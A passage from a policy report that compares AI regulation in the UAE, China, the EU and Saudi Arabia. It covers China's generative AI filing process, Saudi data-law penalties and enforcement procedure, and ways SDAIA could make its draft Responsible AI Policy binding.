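The UAE also has AI guidance from sector regulators. On 23 February, its central bank issued a guidance note on AI for every financial institution it licenses (CBUAE, 2026). The note is not legally binding, but banks should expect supervisors to raise it, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026).

The strictest expectations concern "high-impact decisions", such as whether to approve a loan or pay an insurance claim. Banks should test for bias at least once a year and after major changes to a model, explain AI-driven decisions to customers, and let them ask for human review. The note carries more weight than its legal form suggests because it comes from the body that licenses banks and enforces binding rules on consumer protection and outsourcing. A Saudi sector regulator could give SDAIA's principles similar weight by asking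 about them during inspections.

The other main difference between the two countries is the number of rule-makers. CMS lists four bodies that oversee AI in the UAE, not counting the central bank and the free-zone commissioners. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA writes most of the AI guidance and enforces the data law, although CST and the sector regulators also have roles. The new federal authority makes the UAE look more like Saudi Arabia in this respect, but neither Al Tamimi nor Morgan Lewis reports that the UAE modelled the authority on SDAIA.

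### China's rules, one technology at a time

China has no unified national AI law, as Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) notes. Its regulators have instead issued separate measures for particular technologies, under three general statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview, traces the series from 2022:

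- **Recommendation algorithms (March 2022).** Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and must not use a shopper's habits to charge unreasonably different prices.
- **Synthetic media (January 2023).** The rules cover generated text, voices, music, images and virtual people. They apply to companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer the service.
- **Generative AI (August 2023).** The Interim Measures cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China, including services offered from abroad.
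- **Labelling (September 2025).** Providers must mark AI-generated content in ways that both people and software can detect.
- **Human-like interaction (2026).** The newest measures deal with AI services that imitate a person, such as companion chatbots.

These measures rank below statutes and rely on them for their heavier penalties. That is one reason the amended Cybersecurity Law matters, although its new AI article is mild. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Caixin Global reports that it also covers ethics and risk monitoring. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces its translation of the law by likewise describing the AI additions as language about state support.

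The same amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the fines for failing to meet cybersecurity duties. The maximum rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) for ordinary network operators, and from 1 million to 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure. The new maximums apply only when the consequences are grave. Article 20 itself places no duties on companies, so they can't be fined for breaching it.

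### How a service gets permission to launch

The CAC's main tool is the filing (*bei'an*) of generative AI services. The duty applies to public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning they could influence what people think or move them to act together. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells help with filings, treats most generative products open to the public as likely to need one. Tools that only a company's own staff use generally don't need a filing.

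The procedure depends on who controls the model. A company that builds, fine-tunes or runs its own model needs a full filing. An application that simply calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a lighter registration. For a full filing, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company chooses a Chinese entity as applicant and asks the provincial CAC office for its current requirements.
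2. It documents the model and shows where the training data came from, with licences, contracts and records of how it filtered out illegal material.
3. It tests the model for unlawful output, discrimination, privacy leaks and resistance to prompt attacks. The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions gives the scale as more than 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, plus at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer.
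4. It submits the safety assessment and gives officials working accounts so they can try the product themselves. A safeguard that exists on paper but not in the product is a common cause of delay.
5. The provincial office reviews the file first and the national CAC reviews it second. The company answers questions and fixes what they find.
6. The company receives a filing number, displays it in the product and launches.

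Tech Jacks Solutions puts the usual time at three to six months, or two to three months for a registration. Many services also need a separate algorithm filing with the central CAC, which *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls "dual filing". After launch, providers must keep monitoring outputs, report serious incidents and reassess the model when they change it materially.

China's "filing" is an approval process, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) tests a product and demands repairs before issuing a number. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Sabio reports that the totals had reached 988 and 598 by 30 June 2026, so the CAC cleared 240 more services in six months. In July it added Apple Intelligence,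 Apple's on-device AI.

In 2026, the CAC ran an enforcement campaign whose targets included unfiled services. The regulator can order corrections, suspend an AI function or have an app taken down. For a large company, losing access to Chinese users would cost far more than a 2-million-yuan fine.

China therefore has hard AI law without a comprehensive AI act. Its rules are hard because a regulator checks compliance and can keep a product off the market. Even some formally voluntary texts have this effect. For example, GB/T 45654-2025, the technical standard behind the safety assessment, is formally only a recommended standard, but Sabio describes it as the current baseline for filings.

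Regulating one technology at a time leaves some uses outside every measure. If the retailer used its CV-ranking tool only internally in Shanghai, it would not need a generative AI filing, even if the tool disadvantaged women. The relevant rules would be employment law and the personal information law, which requires automated decisions to be fair and transparent. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers CV ranking directly.

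### Chinese duties and the Saudi draft

SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy would introduce duties that resemble China's, but the details differ:

| | China, in force | Saudi draft, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Providers of public generative AI services, for each model or application | Private entities that develop, operate or deploy AI |
| Check before release | Document review, safety tests and live access for officials | SDAIA accreditation of safety reports and test results, for high-risk systems |
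| What triggers the check | Possible influence on public opinion | The system's risk tier |
| Keeping it current | Updates when the filed information or the model changes | Yearly renewal of the registration certificate |
| Marking of content | Labels people can see or hear, plus metadata | Tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs, plus content tracking |

The closest Saudi counterpart to a Chinese filing is the accreditation of high-risk systems, since registration under the draft applies mainly to the company. The two checks would cover different products. In Saudi Arabia, an internal hiring tool or a public chatbot that writes poems would need accreditation if SDAIA classed it as high-risk. In China, the hiring tool would not need a filing, but the chatbot probably would.

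This difference arises partly because the rules have different purposes. The Interim Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so the Chinese review is partly a form of speech control. The published summaries of the Saudi draft mention bias, safety and traceability, but no equivalent test of political content.

The Saudi draft and China's rules both call for marking synthetic content, but their methods differ. China requires a notice that users can see or hear, which summaries of the Saudi draft do not mention. China also requires a hidden label in the file's metadata, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. The Saudi draft calls for a watermark embedded in the image itself, which can survive a screenshot, so the requirement would be harder to evade but also harder to implement. No published summary traces the Saudi draft to Chinese rules, and the EU also requires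 providers to mark synthetic content, so the similarities do not show that the draft was based on China's rules.

### Two scales for four regimes

People often speak of "strict" and "light" AI regimes as if binding rules and a comprehensive act were the same thing. The four regimes are easier to place on two separate scales:

| | How binding are the AI-specific rules? | How far does one law gather them? |
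|---|---|---|
| EU | High, with fines, though the high-risk duties start in December 2027 | High, in the AI Act |
| China | High for public-facing services, with checks before launch | Low, across separate measures |
| UAE | Low, except in the DIFC | Very low, across federal, free-zone and sector rules |
| Saudi Arabia | Low, with no penalties of their own | No AI law to gather them, though SDAIA writes most of the guidance |

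The EU and China are both near the binding end of the scale from soft law to binding law, for different reasons. The EU's rules carry much larger potential fines and cover many more uses of AI. China already checks generative AI services before release, whereas the EU's pre-release duties for high-risk systems have not started yet.

The UAE ranks slightly higher than Saudi Arabia on AI-specific rules because of Regulation 10, but a company outside the free zones faces more enforceable law in Saudi Arabia, through the PDPL. If SDAIA adopted its draft as summarised, Saudi Arabia would rank higher on both measures. The draft's single policy for all sectors would resemble the EU's design more than China's, although its registration and watermarking duties are close to China's.

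## Will SDAIA move to binding AI rules, and how could it enforce them?

SDAIA will probably make some AI duties binding, since its draft Responsible AI Policy contains them, but it has not announced a date. Even a final policy would be hard to enforce with fines, because Saudi law requires a statutory basis for punishment and the PDPL, the statute SDAIA now uses to fine companies, covers personal data rather than AI. Without an AI statute, SDAIA would have to enforce its rules through government contracts, sector regulators and the PDPL.

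### What observers expect, and what has happened since

In *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (24 July 2026), the consultancy DGA Group expects non-binding texts such as the national risk framework "to be followed in time by binding regulatory instruments". This is the firmest forecast, but it gives no date and doesn't specify whether those instruments would be statutes or SDAIA policies.

Access Partnership was more cautious on 29 April, while the consultation on the draft was still open. It said AI governance was becoming more structured and more relevant to daily business decisions, but told companies that no AI-specific law had arrived "overnight". CMS found no consultation, draft text or timeline for such a law, and said the government favoured soft law over statutes. Its guide is undated and does not mention the draft policy, so CMS may have written it before April.

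These readings conflict less than they seem to, because CMS is writing about a statute and DGA Group is writing about binding instruments of any kind. Both will be right if SDAIA adopts a mandatory policy and the cabinet passes no AI law.

Observers can easily overestimate how binding a Saudi draft is. The International Trade Administration's *National AI Risk Management Framework Released* called the draft risk framework "a key step in establishing regulatory oversight" and said it outlined compliance requirements. The final version is advisory, so either SDAIA softened the text or the agency read too much into it.

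Events since April fit CMS's description better than DGA Group's forecast. The risk framework and CST's guide for technology companies both came out in July without penalties. The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) consulted until 5 August on its *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026), which DGA Group also describes as non-binding. The draft policy is the exception, and SDAIA has not adopted it. Its consultation closed only in May, so the lack of a final text is weak evidence of whether SDAIA will go ahead.

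### What SDAIA's leaders have said

At a press briefing on 14 September 2026 for a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Riyadh, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, warned that fast innovation could add to the risks if people hand important decisions to AI systems without enough oversight. He said the aim was to match innovation with governance that preserves the human role, not to slow innovation down. Al-Eqtisadiah's report on the briefing mentions no commitment to an AI statute.

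He had used stronger language two years earlier, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where he called for "strong regulatory frameworks" and spoke of strict data protection laws, according to Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024). The headline uses "legal", but he said "regulatory", which can also cover guidelines.

SDAIA has taken a clearer position on liability. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026) reports, from an interview with SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, that legal responsibility for harm stays with the developer and the organisation operating the AI system, not the system itself. But no AI statute divides that responsibility between developer and operator. If a vendor's hiring tool discriminated against women, the vendor and the employer could each blame the other, and a court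 would have to decide under general law.

### Should Saudi Arabia stay with soft law?

One argument for soft law is that it can be updated quickly. According to the OECD's entry on the *Responsible AI Policy*, the policy is expected to be updated continuously to keep up with new technology and risks, and SDAIA can make these updates without a royal decree. But an AI statute could also allow quick updates if it left much of its detail to regulations that SDAIA's president issues, as the PDPL does.

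Soft law also gives regulators time to learn. The obstacles listed in the OECD entry are that organisations differ widely in their progress with AI and use inconsistent definitions and methods. If the cabinet wrote definitions into a statute now, it might choose badly. But voluntary schemes give regulators information mostly about volunteers, and a company whose AI system has failed has little reason to tell SDAIA. Compulsory incident reports would provide better evidence, even if SDAIA imposed few other duties.

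The government cares a great deal about attracting investors. According to DGA Group, the national data and AI strategy aims to attract about $20 billion in investment and support 300 startups by 2030. The consultancy urges government bodies to avoid red tape, but it also advises companies to treat consultations and guidelines as signs of future policy and procurement requirements. An investor who follows that advice pays for much of the compliance work even without binding rules, and does so before knowing which duties will become law.

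Uncertainty is therefore a drawback of soft law as well as of regulation. Access Partnership tells companies to build internal controls that they can adapt as Saudi requirements evolve. This is sensible advice, but following it is expensive for a small firm. SDAIA's draft would partly address this problem by applying first to large companies and high-risk sectors. Small firms outside those sectors would have longer to prepare, although the published summaries give no dates for any phase.

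The other main objection is that soft law leaves people like the rejected job applicant in Riyadh with weak remedies. Her case illustrates the difficulty that Abulaban and Belabes see in turning principles into concrete measures. SDAIA can reply that developers and operators remain responsible under existing law. The PDPL does let victims seek compensation, but only when the harm involves a breach of that law.

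On balance, the arguments for soft law are strong against detailed statutory rules but weaker against a short statute that creates a few duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and leaves the rest to SDAIA.

### What SDAIA can enforce now

SDAIA's AI guidelines have legal force only where they overlap with a binding law, as CMS notes. For private companies, the main one is the PDPL. The statute's text, in an English version of the *Personal Data Protection Law* (2024), provides for these penalties and remedies:

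| Violation or loss | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing or publishing sensitive data unlawfully, to harm someone or for personal benefit | Up to two years in prison, a fine of up to SAR 3 million ($800,000), or both | A court, after the Public Prosecution brings the case |
| Any other violation of the law or its regulations | A warning or a fine of up to SAR 5 million ($1.3 million) | An SDAIA committee |
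| A repeat violation | Up to double the maximum fine | The same court or committee |
| Money gained from a violation | Confiscation | A court |
| Damage to an individual, material or moral | Proportionate compensation | A court |

A&O Shearman's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law* reads the SAR 5 million limit as applying to each violation, so a company that broke several rules could owe more.

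A ministry that misused personal data in an AI system, by contrast, would probably not be fined. Article 36 lets committees fine every person with a "special" natural or legal capacity, but the Arabic word for "special" also means "private". That reading makes better sense here because Article 39 separately requires public bodies to discipline employees who break the law.

A case against a company runs roughly as follows, according to the statute and Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026):

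1. A complaint or an inspection brings a possible violation to SDAIA's attention.
2. SDAIA notifies the company, which has five days to respond. Its representative must upload proof of authority to an electronic platform, and SDAIA must approve it, before the representative can read the claim.
3. A committee of at least three people, including a technical specialist and a legal adviser, examines the case. It can demand records, summon people and appoint experts.
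4. The committee chooses a warning or a fine, depending on the type, seriousness and effect of the violation. SDAIA's president, or someone he delegates, must approve the decision.
5. The company receives the decision within 15 days and has 60 days to appeal to a court.
6. Once the decision is final, the committee can have a summary published at the company's expense.

In a case about AI, a company that has not recorded what data its model used, and why, could hardly reconstruct that history within the five-day deadline.

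SDAIA may also seize the "means or tools" used in a violation until the case is decided. If that phrase covers servers or software, SDAIA can already stop some AI systems, but only when they break the data law.

### The 48 decisions

The lawyers Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, found little public information about fines or proceedings under the PDPL. Then, in January 2026, SDAIA announced that its committees had issued 48 decisions during the previous year. Alriyadh Daily published the state news agency's English text as *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*, and the newspaper Okaz published the announcement in Arabic.

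All 48 decisions confirmed a violation and imposed a penalty. They concerned unlawful collection and processing of personal data, disclosure without legal justification, inadequate safeguards, and marketing messages sent without consent. The announcement omits the violators' names, the size of any fine and the number of cases that ended in a warning.

The announcement doesn't mention AI either. One of the companies may have used AI to target its marketing, but nothing in it shows that the committees examined how such a system worked. The decisions are evidence that SDAIA can run an enforcement process, but not that it has enforced rules on AI.

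A later announcement, also in Okaz, reports more fines and warnings without giving a number. Like the earlier one, it doesn't mention AI. The violations this time included failing to report data leaks within 72 hours, failing to appoint a data protection officer, and lacking the means to answer people's requests promptly. The *PDPL Implementing Regulation* (2023) normally gives companies 30 days to act on such a request.

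### AI harms that the PDPL misses

The PDPL regulates what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Some harmful uses of AI fall squarely within it and others fall outside, as these applications of the statute suggest:

| What happens | Does the PDPL help? |
|---|---|
| A clinic's chatbot reveals a patient's records to a stranger | Yes, because the clinic disclosed health data or failed to protect it |
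| A shop trains a model on customer records with no legal basis | Yes, because using the records for training is processing |
| Someone publishes a deepfake made from a real person's photo | Partly. Photos are personal data, but the prison sentence applies only to sensitive data |
| A hiring tool ranks women lower, using CVs that the employer collected lawfully | Only if the employer also broke a data rule, such as the duty to check accuracy |
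| A chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice | No, unless it also mishandles the user's data |
| An AI system misjudges a machine's temperature and starts a fire | No, because no personal data is involved |

The hiring tool is the most awkward case. If HSF Kramer is right that the PDPL covers automated decisions, the law would apply to the tool but wouldn't make an unfair ranking unlawful. The PDPL gives people rights to be informed, to see and obtain their data, and to have it corrected or destroyed. An applicant can use these rights to correct a wrong date on her CV, but they don't entitle her to a fair score.

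### Can a policy alone support fines?

Article 38 of the Basic Law of Governance requires a basis in sharia or statute for any punishment and forbids punishing anyone for acts committed before the relevant text took effect. SDAIA's mandate to follow up on compliance is also subject to statute. A policy that SDAIA adopted alone would therefore be a weak basis for fining a private company. The "deterrent measures" in the draft, as Digital Policy Alert summarises it, would have to rely on another law or stop short of punishment.

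It is less clear whether SDAIA could issue suspension orders. SDAIA could argue that switching off a dangerous system prevents harm rather than punishing anyone, so Article 38 doesn't apply. The company could reply that SDAIA still needs a legal power to shut down part of its business. The company could take that argument to the Board of Grievances, the Saudi administrative judiciary, which can annul decisions that an authority had no power to make.

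An AI statute would need to contain little more than a maximum fine, because SDAIA could then write the detailed duties in regulations. The PDPL provides a precedent. Its Article 36 punishes violations of "the Law or the Regulations", and SDAIA's president issues those regulations after consulting other authorities.

SDAIA could use this power for AI without a new statute. It could amend the PDPL's regulations to require bias tests or human review when an AI system makes decisions with personal data. The DIFC did something similar when it added Regulation 10 to its data protection rules. These duties would have to stay within the purposes of the data law, so they could cover the hiring tool but not the machine that caught fire.

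### Other ways to enforce the draft policy

Registration would help SDAIA identify which companies to watch, and the yearly renewal that Digital Policy Alert describes would give it a chance to question them each year. But a company that didn't register or renew might lose little unless someone else asked to see the certificate before granting a licence or signing a contract.

**Audits** could build on a system that SDAIA is already creating for personal data. The PDPL lets SDAIA license firms that audit data processing and firms that certify compliance. It consulted on licensing standards for both until 6 August, according to DGA Group. The same firms could learn to test AI systems, but their PDPL licences would not entitle them to inspect systems that use no personal data.

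Enforcing AI rules through **procurement** would require the least new law. A ministry buying a chatbot could require the vendor to register and send regular safety reports. If the vendor stopped reporting, the ministry could withhold payment or end the contract without needing legal power to impose penalties. Akhbaar24 reports that SDAIA's draft "AI First" policy encourages public bodies to adopt more AI, which may increase the state's influence as a buyer. Procurement rules would not cover companies that sell only to private customers, such as a vendor that supplies hiring tools to retailers.

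**Sector regulators** already have their own enforcement powers. CMS names the central bank, the food and drug authority and the civil aviation authority among the bodies whose requirements increasingly apply to AI. If the central bank turned parts of SDAIA's policy into rules for lenders, banks would have to comply with them as they do with their other obligations. Coverage would be uneven, because binding rules for a bank's credit-scoring tool might not extend to a shop's hiring tool.

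**A new statute** would close these gaps but take the longest. The PDPL is a discouraging precedent because it took three years to become fully enforceable. When the king issued it in September 2021, the law firm Baker McKenzie expected it to take effect in March 2022, with another year for companies to comply. It took effect in September 2023, and full enforcement began a year later. An AI statute issued in 2027 on the same timetable would be fully enforceable in 2030.

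In the near term, the policy is therefore most likely to affect companies through contracts and sector rules. The draft's plan to start with large companies and high-risk sectors would suit both methods, because many of those companies already sell to the government or answer to a regulator.

### SDAIA as regulator, operator and promoter

SDAIA has a stake in the industry it regulates. According to DGA Group, it oversees three agencies: the National Data Management Office, which writes data rules; the National Information Center, which runs national data infrastructure; and the National Center for AI, which promotes research and deployment. The national strategy that guides SDAIA also sets targets for investment and startups. If a strict safety decision delayed an important AI project, SDAIA could miss those targets.

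The draft policy would make this conflict worse. Suppose the National Center for AI built a high-risk system to decide which hospital patients to treat first. Under the draft as summarised, SDAIA would have to accredit the safety tests of its own agency's system.

Evidence is mixed on whether SDAIA's enforcement is independent. Clyde & Co calls the PDPL committees independent and notes their members' fixed terms. But under the *Personal Data Protection Law*, SDAIA's president forms the committees, sets their working rules and members' pay, and approves their decisions, either personally or through a delegate. The committees are therefore not independent of SDAIA, though they may be independent of the companies whose cases they hear. The courts provide the outside check, but a company can appeal to them only after a committee rules against it, so these appeals don't address cases SDAIA chose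 not to pursue.

An earlier plan to change who supervises the PDPL would not have solved the problem. Saleh and colleagues and Baker McKenzie explain that when the law was new, the government considered moving its supervision from SDAIA to the National Data Management Office after two years. SDAIA oversees that office, so it would have kept authority over the law's supervision.

SDAIA presents promoting and regulating AI as parts of the same job. It said the draft policy would balance innovation with responsible adoption, according to Alriyadh Daily, and Al-Ghamdi said much the same in September. A practical argument for combining the two roles is that people who run large AI systems know how they fail, and few regulators can afford to hire such people separately. There is still the question of who should check SDAIA's own systems. The government could give that task to an outside assessor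 and let the PDPL committees issue decisions without the president's approval, while leaving the rest of SDAIA intact.
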